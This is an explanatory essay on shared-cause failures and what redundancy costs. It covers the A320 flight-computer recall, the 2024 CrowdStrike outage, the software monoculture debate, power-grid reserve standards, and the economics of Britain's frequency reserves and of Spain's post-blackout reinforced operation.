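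The A320's redundancy limited the harm. The autopilot stayed engaged, and the aircraft had a second ELAC and three flight computers of a different type. But these backups couldn't prevent the first few seconds of descent. Redundancy protects better against a computer that stops than against one that briefly sends a harmful command, because the command can break the structure before a backup takes over. Although each A320 had different types of flight computer, thousands of the aircraft had the same ELAC software.

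It remained unclear exactly how radiation had caused the fault. In July 2026, EASA still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), safety engineer Peter Ladkin asked why new software would make a computer more sensitive to radiation. He suggested that L104 might contain an action that depends on easily corrupted data, or that its hardware might differ. Airlines could go back to L103+ before anyone settled the question.

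Returning to the old version meant giving up L104, which was itself a safety upgrade according to Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025). EASA now also accepts later ELACs that don't have the problem, so the return need not be permanent.

### An update that reached everyone at once

After one A320 pitched down, regulators took thousands out of service as a precaution until technicians had changed their computers. By contrast, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024, computers failed within minutes of one another.

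CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks on a computer, and the company regularly sends it files that describe suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a new file for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash that followed to this file, which required 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing input, it read memory outside the list of inputs and crashed. Windows crashed too, because Falcon runs in its core.

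Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of file in March and released several without trouble. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the company relied on those results and on an automatic checker, which approved the faulty file because of a bug. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing every time they started. They couldn't download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29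 July.

A staged release would have prevented most of the 8.5 million crashes. In a staged release, the supplier first sends an update to a small group of users, and continues only if their systems keep working. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Even 1,000 machines would have revealed the fault, because it crashed almost every computer that loaded the file. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not files like this one. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists additional release stages and checks among the changes the company made afterwards.

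Staged release creates a brief period of diversity, when some users run the old version and others the new one. It costs much less than maintaining two products, but it delays the update for most users. The delay matters for security software because the last group to receive a file waits longest for protection against a new attack.

A trial also works only for faults that appear quickly and often. A trial on 1,000 machines has about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects three machines in 1,000 during the trial. Rarer faults can easily pass unnoticed. Thousands of A320s flew with L104 before the JetBlue incident. A trial on 60 aircraft would take, on average, 100 times as long to produce one such incident as a fleet of 6,000.

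Using different operating systems provided some protection. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux and macOS computers did not use the faulty file. A hospital with both Windows and Linux computers could have kept its Linux machines running, but this would have helped only if staff could do the same work on them.

### Is a mixture of systems harder to attack?

Computer security experts were arguing about software monoculture long before the CrowdStrike failure, though their main concern was deliberate attacks. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses could infect them at the same time. They also accused Microsoft of making it hard for customers to leave. The report came from a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, but its central argument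 would apply to any dominant supplier. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (2003) quotes Perry Metzger, one of the authors, as saying the problem would be the same if every machine ran Mac OS X.

Geer and colleagues suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. An even split would spare half the machines from an attack on one system, but it wouldn't slow the attack by much. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, which spread by itself between computers running a Microsoft database, initially doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds. If half of those computers had used another database, the worm would have found vulnerable computers half as often and infections would have doubled every 17 seconds, still far too fast for staff to respond.

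Businesses largely ignored the advice. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, they judged that diversification would cost more than it returned. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the advice, later found flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that a second operating system requires more expertise and money, though not twice as much. He thinks one system that experts have secured is much safer than two that less expert staff have set up. He also thinks two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America or the millions of genomes in nature.

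Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, go further and recommend a monoculture, provided that software automatically makes each copy slightly different. (This is Fred Schneider, the Cornell computer scientist, not Bruce Schneier.) The argument grew out of a workshop they held for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, presents the workshop's findings, which distinguish three kinds of attack.

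| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of using the same system everywhere | Effect of mixing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the computer | Experts can check one set-up carefully | Staff have more set-ups to get right |
| Technology | A programming or design error | The same attack works on every computer | The attack works on only some computers |
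| Trust | Computers that trust others on their network | Attackers have fewer ways to reach the first computer | Attackers can enter through the weakest system |

Suppose each system has a 10% chance of containing an error that an attacker can use. With one system throughout the network, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting into every computer. With five unrelated systems, the attacker has a 41% chance of getting into at least one, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting into all five directly. Mixing systems therefore helps if the main danger is losing every computer, but makes things worse if one compromised computer gives access to the rest, as often happens on an office network.

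Birman and Schneider's recommendation depends on the judgement that configuration attacks are the most common. The workshop participants had no data to confirm this, but suggested that the National Security Agency could confirm it. They also expected attackers to change their methods once the easy mistakes were gone. A monoculture would then need protection against technology attacks, so they also wanted automated diversity.

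One form of automated diversity changes where a program keeps its data in memory each time it runs. The program still does the same job, but an attack that relies on finding something at a particular location will usually fail. Windows Vista did this for the operating system, but Windows XP did not. Changing memory locations costs far less than buying and supporting a second product, because staff still learn and manage only one.

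Varying the copies of a program stops attacks only with some probability, and often turns a break-in into a crash, which is little help to a military commander who needs the computer to keep working. It also makes faults harder to investigate, and it can't correct a mistake in what the program is meant to do. If CrowdStrike had rearranged the memory of every copy of Falcon, each copy would still have tried to read an input that wasn't there.

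### Repairing one design

A common design can make repairs easier. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose in *Application Communities* that identical copies of a program watch together for faults and attacks, with any copy that finds a problem warning the others. With many copies, each can do a small part of the checking. Airbus likewise needed to choose one remedy, which technicians everywhere could then apply to the same type of computer.

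The repair also has to reach the broken systems. Airbus and CrowdStrike both had an earlier version that worked. Airline technicians could get to the flight computers and load it, but many Falcon users had to visit their computers one by one. A supplier can prepare for this by letting a system restart without its newest update, so that a faulty update doesn't block its own replacement. But if the supplier keeps an old version ready, engineers must check that it still works with current equipment, and attackers may have discovered its weaknesses since the supplier replaced it.

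Going back to an earlier version doesn't help if the fault was always there or is in a physical part. Airlines can choose Pratt & Whitney or CFM International engines for the A320neo, the newest generation of the A320. Pratt & Whitney's engines wore out sooner than expected, and in 2023 the company also disclosed that contaminated metal could cause some parts to crack. Hundreds of aircraft had to stop flying while their engines waited for inspection or repair, which could take up to 300 days. Aircraft with CFM engines did not have these faults, so having two suppliers kept part of the world's A320neo fleet in service.

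That protection mostly helped the industry as a whole rather than individual airlines, many of which choose one engine to save on training and spares. The Indian airline Go First, which relied on Pratt & Whitney engines for its A320neos, filed for insolvency in May 2023 with about half its fleet grounded. It blamed the engines, but Pratt & Whitney rejected the claim. Its rival IndiGo also grounded dozens of aircraft with Pratt & Whitney engines, but it had other A320neos with CFM engines and kept growing. IndiGo was much larger and financially stronger, so its second engine supplier probably explains only part of the difference.

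## How do power grids decide how much spare capacity to pay for?

An airline that buys all its engines from one company bears much of the risk itself. Electricity customers can't easily choose their own risk of a blackout, because they share the same lines and power stations. Regulators and grid operators therefore decide how much spare capacity to hold, and customers pay for it in their bills. One rule covers minute-to-minute operation, and another covers how many power stations the grid will need in future years.

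### Surviving the loss of any one element

Operators have to meet the N-1 rule before anything goes wrong. They keep checking what would happen if any one line, transformer or power station failed, and change which plants are running if a failure would overload the rest. Keith Bell, a power engineer at the University of Strathclyde, describes the British version in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026), which he wrote for Ofgem, the British energy regulator. The British rule lists the losses that the grid must survive without overloaded equipment, unacceptable voltage or frequency, or instability.

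The rule costs money because lines and plants have to run below their capacity. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, connect a city to cheap power stations. If one line fails, its flow moves to the other at once, so the operator can't let the pair carry more than 1,000 MW, half their combined capacity. If the city needs 1,400 MW, local plants have to supply the other 400 MW. If their power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour, the rule costs $16,000 an hour. With more lines, a smaller share of capacity has to stay idle. Four equal lines, for example, can run at three-quarters of their combined capacity.

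Operators can reduce this cost by responding quickly to failures. A line takes time to overheat, so it can briefly carry extra power. If each line in the example can carry 1,200 MW for 20 minutes, the operator can send the city 1,200 MW and increase local generation only after a failure. That halves the cost to $8,000 an hour, but the local plants must respond within 20 minutes.

Plants also hold back output to cover the sudden loss of another plant. If the largest plant supplies 1,000 MW, ten others might each keep 100 MW in reserve and give up the profit from selling it. Larger plants therefore impose a cost on the rest of the grid. The largest single loss that Britain has to cover will rise to 1,800 MW when the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C in England start running.

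N-1 gives less protection when elements fail together. Two circuits often hang from the same towers, and Bell reports that faults on an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as frequent in bad weather as in normal weather. The British standard therefore also covers the loss of both circuits on one set of towers, but allows up to 1,500 MW of customer demand to be cut off. In bad weather the limit falls to 300 MW, unless meeting it would be significantly more expensive. Engineers call the risk from failures outside the standard's list "residual risk", and Bell says they usually assume it is small without calculating it.

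### One day in ten years

Even a grid that meets N-1 every hour can have too little generating capacity on a very hot or cold day. North American planners have for decades tried to limit such shortages to one day in ten years. They simulate many years of weather, demand and breakdowns, count the days on which demand exceeds supply, and adjust capacity until the average is 0.1 days a year. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States and serves more than 67 million people, applies this form of the standard in its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043*. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011), an order by the federal energy regulator, approved a rule requiring planners in part of the country to use the criterion in their yearly assessments.

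Planners usually express the result as a reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds expected peak demand. The standard grew out of engineering practice rather than a comparison of the cost of plants with the cost of shortages. An economist would instead add capacity until another megawatt costs more than the harm it prevents.

Let C be the yearly cost of one megawatt of capacity. Let V be the value of lost load, which is the estimated harm to customers from one megawatt-hour not supplied, and let H be the expected hours of shortage a year. One more megawatt supplies one more megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage, so it prevents harm worth V × H a year. It is worth adding as long as V × H is greater than C. Each addition also reduces H, so the best amount of capacity is reached when

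V × H = C, or H = C / V.

At $100,000 per megawatt-year and $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the optimum is five hours of shortage a year. If the grid is short for eight hours a year, another megawatt prevents $160,000 of harm and is worth buying. If it is short for three hours, another megawatt prevents only $60,000. (C is the cost that remains after the plant's profit from selling electricity in normal hours.)

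The British government used this test in 2013. It estimated the cost of new capacity at about £47,000 per megawatt-year and the value of lost load at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.8 hours a year, which the government rounded to a standard of three.

The same equation shows what value of lost load would justify the American standard of one day in ten years. If that means 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, the implied value is near $42,000 per megawatt-hour. Planners who count days or events, however, treat a three-hour shortage as one day or one event, so the expected hours of shortage can be far fewer.

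| Reading of the standard | Hours of shortage a year | Implied value of lost load, at $100,000 per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours in ten years | 2.4 | $42,000 per MWh |
| One six-hour shortage in ten years | 0.6 | $167,000 per MWh |
| One three-hour shortage in ten years | 0.3 | $333,000 per MWh |

An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hour. At $20,000 per megawatt-hour, an hour-long outage does about $24 of harm to that home, compared with $400 on the last reading in the table.

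These differences have caused confusion. Astrape Consulting had to refile *Expected Unserved Energy and Reserve Margin Implications of Various Reliability Standards* (2015) with Texas regulators, correcting "1-day-in-10-years" to "1-event-in-10-years". The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* summarises a survey for FERC in which differences in definitions and accounting changed the required reserve margin by more than five percentage points. On a grid with a peak demand of 100,000 MW, five points is 5,000 MW, or $500 million a year at the price in the example.

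### Too strict, or strict enough?

*Estimating the Economically Optimal Reserve Margin in ERCOT* (Newell, Spees and colleagues, 2014) applied the economic test to Texas, whose grid operator is ERCOT. The best reserve margin by that test was 9% to 11%, compared with the 13% to 15% needed to meet the standard of one day in ten years (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Economists Analyze Economically-Optimal Planning Reserve Margin for Texas Power Market*).

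Texas did not require companies to hold a reserve margin, and relied on high prices during shortages to attract investment. The price of reserves there depends on the value of lost load multiplied by the probability of losing load (The Brattle Group, 2018). At $20,000 and 5%, a megawatt of reserve earns $1,000 an hour. Over a year, such payments add up to V × H, the amount a new plant should receive under the economic test. Newell and colleagues expected the market to support a margin of 11.5%, slightly above the optimum but below the traditional standard.

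PJM's standard also looked expensive. Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020), in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, found that the capacity PJM bought implied a very high value of lost load. They suggested buying capacity by the month, because PJM needs less in mild months. Their university, Carnegie Mellon, said monthly or seasonal buying could have cut PJM's reserve margin from 26.6% to 22.9% and saved $315 million a year.

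There are still reasons to hold more spare capacity than the simple test recommends. The Texas optimum is "risk-neutral", which means it weighs a small chance of disaster only by its average cost. Customers may prefer to pay extra for protection against the worst years, as they do when they buy insurance. The extra cost is also fairly small. With a peak demand of 70,000 MW, four more percentage points of reserve would cost about $280 million a year, or less than $1 for each megawatt-hour that Texans used at the time. Spare plants can also save money when nobody loses power, because they limit price spikes and emergency purchases. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2021) therefore recommends adding an economic analysis to the one-in-ten standard.

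The value of lost load is uncertain. Bell points out that it depends on what people are using electricity for, whether they have an alternative and how long the outage lasts. Losing power for an hour on a mild afternoon is much less harmful than losing it for three days in a freeze, but a standard that counts events gives them equal weight.

### When cold stops many plants at once

Any calculation of shortages depends on how often plants fail together. Planners traditionally assumed that each plant fails independently, with a probability that stays the same all year.

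Suppose a grid has 100 equal plants, needs 85 of them every day, and each is out of service 5% of the time. If they fail independently, more than 15 are out on about one day in 27,000, or once in 74 years. Now suppose that one day in 100 is extremely cold, and each plant has a 20% chance of being out on such a day. If the chance on other days is slightly lower, so that the average is still 5%, the grid runs short on about three days a year, more than 200 times as often. Cold weather raises the risk of failure for every plant on the same days, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. On a real grid, extreme cold also raises demand.

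During several days of severe cold in February 2021, about 30,000 MW of Texas's coal, gas and nuclear capacity was out of service, roughly twice what the grid operator, ERCOT, had assumed in its most severe planning case for that winter. Instruments and pipes froze at power plants. Gas wells and processing plants also froze, so some power plants that could still run lacked fuel. Utilities then cut off electricity to some gas facilities that nobody had registered as essential, which reduced the fuel supply further.

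During the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 MW of demand, and the cuts lasted about 70 hours. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Customers went without roughly a million megawatt-hours, a loss of $20 billion if the value of lost load is $20,000 per megawatt-hour. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the storm's total cost at $80 billion to $130 billion. Some of that damage would have happened even with the power on, but the gap between the two figures suggests that a value of lost load based on short outages is too low for a long freeze.

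In December 2022, another storm hit a much larger area. Federal investigators found that unplanned outages removed about 90,500 MW of capacity in the eastern United States at the worst point. Several utilities in the South-East, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, cut off customers. The Authority had never had to do so before. PJM lost almost a quarter of its capacity, mostly from gas plants. It avoided cutting off customers, but had to ask them to use less electricity.

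A higher reserve margin would not have helped much if the extra plants had also been poorly insulated gas plants that depended on the same wells and pipelines. They would have added to the average supply but failed on the days when the grid needed them.

Engineers had evidence of the problem before either storm, because severe cold in January 2014 left 22% of PJM's capacity unavailable on one day. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt, 2019) replaces the assumption that plants fail independently with a model in which the chance that a working plant breaks down, or that a broken one returns, depends on conditions such as temperature and demand. The paper estimates the effect of temperature for six types of generator. When the model includes this effect, one cold spell makes many plants more likely to be out at the same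 time.

Cold can make outages both more frequent and longer. PJM (2023) gives the example of a generator that broke down more often in extreme heat and extreme cold. It returned to service sooner in the heat but stayed out of service in the cold. An average failure rate for the whole year doesn't show either effect.

### Paying for what a plant adds in a shortage

PJM now pays plants according to how much they help when the grid is short of power. It measures this with effective load-carrying capability (ELCC), which compares a plant with a perfectly reliable one. Planners simulate the grid at the one-in-ten standard, add a small amount of one type of plant and calculate how much the shortages shrink. If 100 MW of gas turbines helps as much as 59 MW of perfectly reliable capacity, they get a rating of 59%.

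A plant that works 95% of the year but only 60% of the time during shortages therefore gets a rating near 60%. The table compares PJM's newest ratings, from *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, with those in *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*.

| Type of capacity | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Customers paid to use less | 91% | 90% |
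| Coal | 85% | 84% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 78% | 75% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 67% | 59% |
| Offshore wind | 60% | 65% |
| Four-hour storage | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% |

Plant owners can use these ratings to estimate how much fuel diversity is worth. A gas turbine that can also burn oil is rated 17 percentage points higher than one that burns only gas, largely because it can keep running if the gas supply fails. In the auction for 2028/29, capacity sold for $325 per megawatt-day, or about $119,000 per megawatt-year. At that price, 17 points are worth about $20,000 a year for each megawatt of turbine, which an owner can compare with the cost of oil tanks, fuel and regular tests.

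The ratings also depend on what else is on the grid. Solar panels add little when most of the remaining shortages come on dark winter mornings and evenings. Four-hour storage helps less in a long cold spell than in a short evening peak. Ten-hour storage has a rating of 76%. A plant's rating can change when the mix of plants or the demand forecast changes, even if the plant itself works as before.

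This makes it harder for investors to predict their income. The rating for gas-only turbines fell by eight points from one auction to the next, which would reduce their capacity payments by 12% if the price stayed the same. Severe cold is rare, so a few past storms can strongly affect the estimates. The ratings may be too low if owners have since insulated their plants, but a storm colder or longer than any on record could show that they are too high.

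Giving plants less credit also means buying more of them or accepting more risk. PJM (2026) reports that the auction for 2028/29 secured 138,318 MW of rated capacity, which costs about $16.4 billion a year at the auction price. Even with capacity that some utilities arranged for themselves, PJM was 6,831 MW short of the amount needed for the one-in-ten standard. The price had reached a limit approved by FERC, which protects customers from very high prices but also kept the price from rising further to attract more sellers. Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that the previous auction was also short, by about 6,500 MW.

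### Britain compares the cost of reserves with the risk left

Britain's grid operator, NESO, publishes a more direct comparison of cost and risk. It covers sudden losses of power, which can disconnect customers within seconds even if the country has enough power stations. British electricity has a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. When supply suddenly drops below demand, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it reaches 48.8 Hz, automatic switches start to disconnect customers in stages to stop the whole grid from collapsing.

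On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a UK power line. Stoker's *UK battery storage firms eye post-blackout opportunities* reports that two large power plants then failed, about 1.1 million customers were affected, and the operator had about 1,000 MW of flexible reserve. That was enough to cover one large loss, but the grid lost almost 1,900 MW in total. The lightning caused a brief voltage dip that both plants should have tolerated, and Bell adds that safety devices also disconnected many small generators. Operators restored power within about 45 minutes, but rail disruption lasted much longer because some trains had shut themselves down and needed a technician to restart them.

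After the blackout, the operator had to start assessing these risks in a regular report, which Ofgem must approve. The latest edition, NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025), compares two ways to limit a fall in frequency. The first is the inertia of heavy spinning machines in power stations, which release stored energy as they slow down and so delay the fall. The second is a service called Dynamic Containment, in which batteries inject power within about a second.

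The amount of inertia determines how fast the frequency falls at first. The rate, in hertz per second, is

50 × P / (2 × E),

where P is the power lost, in gigawatts, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s). For a loss of 1.8 gigawatts, 90 GVA.s keeps the rate at 0.5 Hz per second, the limit NESO uses. The plant that fails takes about 12 GVA.s with it, so NESO proposed a minimum of 102 GVA.s, down from 120.

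Inertia is expensive when wind and solar farms could supply most of the power. NESO assumes it has to pay a gas plant £112.50 per megawatt-hour to run, and a wind farm another £42.50 to reduce its output by the same amount. For a gas plant running at 250 MW, that is almost £39,000 an hour. NESO estimated that a lower minimum for inertia would cut the annual cost of controlling frequency by £96 million, from £266 million to £170 million, and require only about £22,000 of additional battery reserve to keep the risk almost unchanged.

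NESO also calculated the effect of adding more battery reserve. The last column of the table, derived from NESO's rounded figures, shows how much each additional 100 MW costs per frequency fall below 49.2 Hz that it prevents.

| Extra reserve | Extra cost a year | Fall below 49.2 Hz | Fall to 48.8 Hz | Cost per fall below 49.2 Hz prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years | – |
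| 100 MW | £1.6 million | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years | £24 million |
| 200 MW | £3.2 million | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years | £48 million |
| 300 MW | £4.8 million | Once in 28 years | Once in 31 years | £210 million |
| 400 MW | £6.5 million | Once in 30 years | Once in 32 years | £680 million |

NESO recommended 200 MW because the benefit falls sharply after that. This is a sensible way to choose among the options, but it doesn't show that any of them is worth the money. Customers lose power only when the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz. The 200 MW prevents one such event in almost 200 years, so each event prevented costs about £600 million. The 2019 blackout cut off about 1,000 MW for less than an hour, which at £17,000 per megawatt-hour cost about £13 million.

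The reserve could still be worth buying if it prevents a national collapse. Losing 30,000 MW for a day would do about £12 billion of harm at the same value per MWh. If about one in 20 of the prevented events would have led to such a collapse, the reserve would pay for itself. NESO didn't make this calculation, and Bell notes that NESO's method provides no way to judge which probabilities are acceptable. NESO also wanted to help the battery market grow before larger power stations arrive.

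The least reliable estimates are for how often plants fail together. After reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, NESO raised its estimate for large simultaneous losses from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. This was the main reason its estimate for grid frequency falling below 49.2 Hz, before adding reserve, rose from once in 27 years to once in seven. Britain has disconnected customers in this way only twice since 1990, in 2008 and 2019, too few times to test an estimate of once in 26 years.

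Covering every simultaneous loss in NESO's model would cost another £20 million a year, or about £520 million for each disconnection prevented. That is slightly better value than the 200 MW NESO recommended. NESO rejected full coverage mainly because it would sometimes need up to 3,000 MW of fast reserve, more than the market could supply, and the extra demand might raise prices.

Some companies doubted NESO's model, and Bell agreed with its general approach but found the evidence too unclear to be convincing. The model assumes that frequency is the same everywhere, but after a fault it varies between regions and can trigger protective switches in one place but not another. Bell also asked whether automatically disconnecting customers would still work, because doing so now also disconnects rooftop solar panels and other small generators. In December 2025 Ofgem withheld approval of the proposal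 and asked for more evidence. It approved the plan in May 2026, after NESO explained its assumptions more fully (Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026).

Batteries also bring a shared cause of failure that spinning machines mostly avoid. A generator releases its stored energy automatically as it slows, but a battery has to measure the frequency and respond through software. Bell warned that many installations may use similar software, so they could all have the same mistake. He recommended better control of software updates, more evidence that the batteries respond reliably in different conditions, and a study of the lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. NESO will introduce the lower minimum in stages, first running the grid at 110 GVA.s for at least ten weeks, twice as long as it had planned.

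## What has Spain paid to avoid a second blackout?

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity, although they had enough power stations to meet demand. Two days later, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, began paying more gas plants to run to prevent another blackout. It has published the cost at intervals since, so the cost can be compared with the harm from a blackout.

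### How rising voltage disconnected the plants

This blackout began with rising voltage, whereas the British blackout of 2019 began with falling frequency. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Long power lines produce reactive power when they carry little electricity.

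Power plants disconnect themselves when the voltage is high enough to damage their equipment. If a plant was absorbing reactive power, losing it raises the voltage further, which can disconnect the next plant. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces this sequence. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 MW of generation in Granada, then 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and another 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

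The first loss was much smaller than the failures a grid must survive under the N-1 rule. All three losses totaled about 2,000 MW, or 8% of the 25,638 MW of Spanish demand that Digital Substation reports. But every nearby plant was exposed to the same rising voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so there was little margin before plants disconnected. More plants with the same settings would have disconnected too. Automatic switches began cutting off customers, as they would in a shortage, but this couldn't stop the collapse. Lower demand leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

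Several things that should have held the voltage down did not. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required, and faced no financial consequence under those rules. Red Eléctrica had reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but its staff switched them by hand and had only about 58% of their capacity connected at 12:32. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had damped swings in the grid's power flows, but their measures also raised the voltage.

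### What reinforced operation costs

Spain's electricity market accepts the cheapest offers for the next day without checking whether the resulting mix of plants can control the voltage. Red Eléctrica checks this afterwards, then orders some plants to run and others to produce less, changes known as technical restrictions. Under "reinforced operation", Red Eléctrica applies a stricter check and orders more synchronous plants to run, mostly gas. Their generators spin in step with the grid and can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes.

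Gas plants cost more to run than the wind and solar plants they displace, and each gas plant's owner receives the price it bids. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports that energy for technical restrictions cost an average of €165 per megawatt-hour in 2025, compared with about €65 in the ordinary market.

Reinforced operation cost Spain €783 million up to August 2026, according to the figure Red Eléctrica's head of operations gave a parliamentary inquiry that September, reported in El Periódico's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones la 'operación reforzada' tras el apagón* (2026). Of this, €516 million was for 2025 and €267 million for 2026, so the average monthly cost roughly halved, from about €65 million to €33 million. Red Eléctrica's *'Reinforced' scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* had earlier reported €422 million for May to October 2025. The Olive Press' *Spain's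 nationwide blackout one year on* (2026) gives the operator's total up to March 2026 as €666 million, or about €15 a year for a typical household on the regulated tariff.

These totals cover only the restrictions that Red Eléctrica attributes to reinforced operation. PwC's *El coste de la Operación Reforzada* (2026) compared all technical restrictions from May to December 2025 with the same months of 2024. The restrictions cost €115 million a month more in 2025, or €920 million over the eight months. PwC estimated the cost to households on the regulated tariff at 10 cents a day, while Red Eléctrica estimated it at 3 or 4 cents.

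PwC's method probably overstates the cost, because spending on restrictions was already rising as Spain added wind and solar plants, from €724 million in 2021 to €2,057 million in 2024. But PwC complains that Red Eléctrica has not published its criteria, so outsiders can't check the lower figure. That figure may be too low if buying more gas power let plant owners charge more for restrictions Red Eléctrica would have needed anyway. In 2025 the energy used for restrictions rose by 47% and its cost by 63%, so each megawatt-hour became about 11% more expensive.

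Other cost claims seem to include more than reinforced operation. El Periódico's *Iberdrola eleva a 180 millones el impacto del plan 'antiapagón' de REE* (2025) reports that Iberdrola, one of Spain's largest power companies, attributed €150 million of costs to the measures in its accounts for the first half of 2025. The measures had been running for two months by then, which at Red Eléctrica's average rate would have cost the whole country about €140 million. El Español's *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026) links to a claim of €3,570 million, close to the €3,600 million that Red Eléctrica reports for all its adjustment services in the first eight months of 2026.

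### How many blackouts would it have to prevent?

The measure cost €666 million in the first 11 months, equivalent to €727 million a year. Shortly after the blackout, CEOE, Spain's main business association, estimated the damage at €1.6 billion. On those figures, the measure breaks even if it prevents one such blackout about every 2.2 years (€1.6 billion divided by €727 million).

CEOE's figure was an early estimate of lost output. Another approach is to multiply the electricity that customers went without by the value of lost load. Digital Substation reports that Spain took 16 hours to restore supply. If power came back at a steady rate, customers missed half of 25,638 MW × 16 hours, or about 205,000 megawatt-hours. At €20,000 per megawatt-hour, roughly the British value from the previous section, the harm comes to €4.1 billion. This rough estimate falls within the €2.25 billion to €4.5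 billion that RBC, an investment bank, estimated at the time.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Break-even if a blackout costs €1.6 billion | Break-even if it costs €4.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| €727 million (Red Eléctrica, first 11 months) | One every 2.2 years | One every 5.6 years |
| €400 million (Red Eléctrica, January to August 2026) | One every 4 years | One every 10 years |
| €1,380 million (PwC, May to December 2025) | One every 1.2 years | One every 3 years |

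The measure costs €400 million a year, and a blackout causes €4.1 billion of harm. To break even, the measure has to lower the annual chance of a blackout by about ten percentage points, for example from 12% to 2%. That is a large reduction for an event with no precedent in Europe. If Spain would otherwise have one such blackout every 20 years, preventing each one would cost €8 billion, about twice the harm it would cause.

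But the risk in May 2025 was probably much higher than that. Most of the plants still had the same settings and rules as in April, and nobody yet knew exactly what had gone wrong. In October 2025 Red Eléctrica warned of new rapid voltage changes and asked for urgent changes to the rules. Reinforced operation therefore looks like a reasonable emergency measure, but it would be hard to justify at its 2025 cost once the plants control voltage properly.

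This estimate of the harm leaves out deaths. The Olive Press links seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. Three of those who died in Spain were members of one family, poisoned by generator fumes. At €3 million each, roughly the value European transport planners use, the Spanish deaths add €21 million, or 0.5%, to the harm. This count may miss people who died because the blackout worsened an illness, but even 100 deaths would only move the break-even from ten years to about 11. Including Portugal's lost electricity would add about €0.7 billion to the harm.

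However, the bill overstates the cost to Spain as a whole. Some of the €165 per megawatt-hour pays for fuel and wear, but the rest is profit, which is a transfer from customers to the plants' shareholders.

### Cheaper ways to control the voltage

Red Eléctrica could get the same voltage control while burning less gas by using synchronous condensers. These are spinning machines, like a power station's generator but with no turbine or fuel, that absorb or supply reactive power. In 2025 the government proposed about €750 million of grid investment for voltage control and stability, including such machines. Red Eléctrica, which would own the new equipment and earn a regulated return on it, estimates that equipment of this kind could reduce the cost of technical restrictions by about 15%. That would have been about €500 million in 2025, so the equipment could pay for itself within two years of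 starting work.

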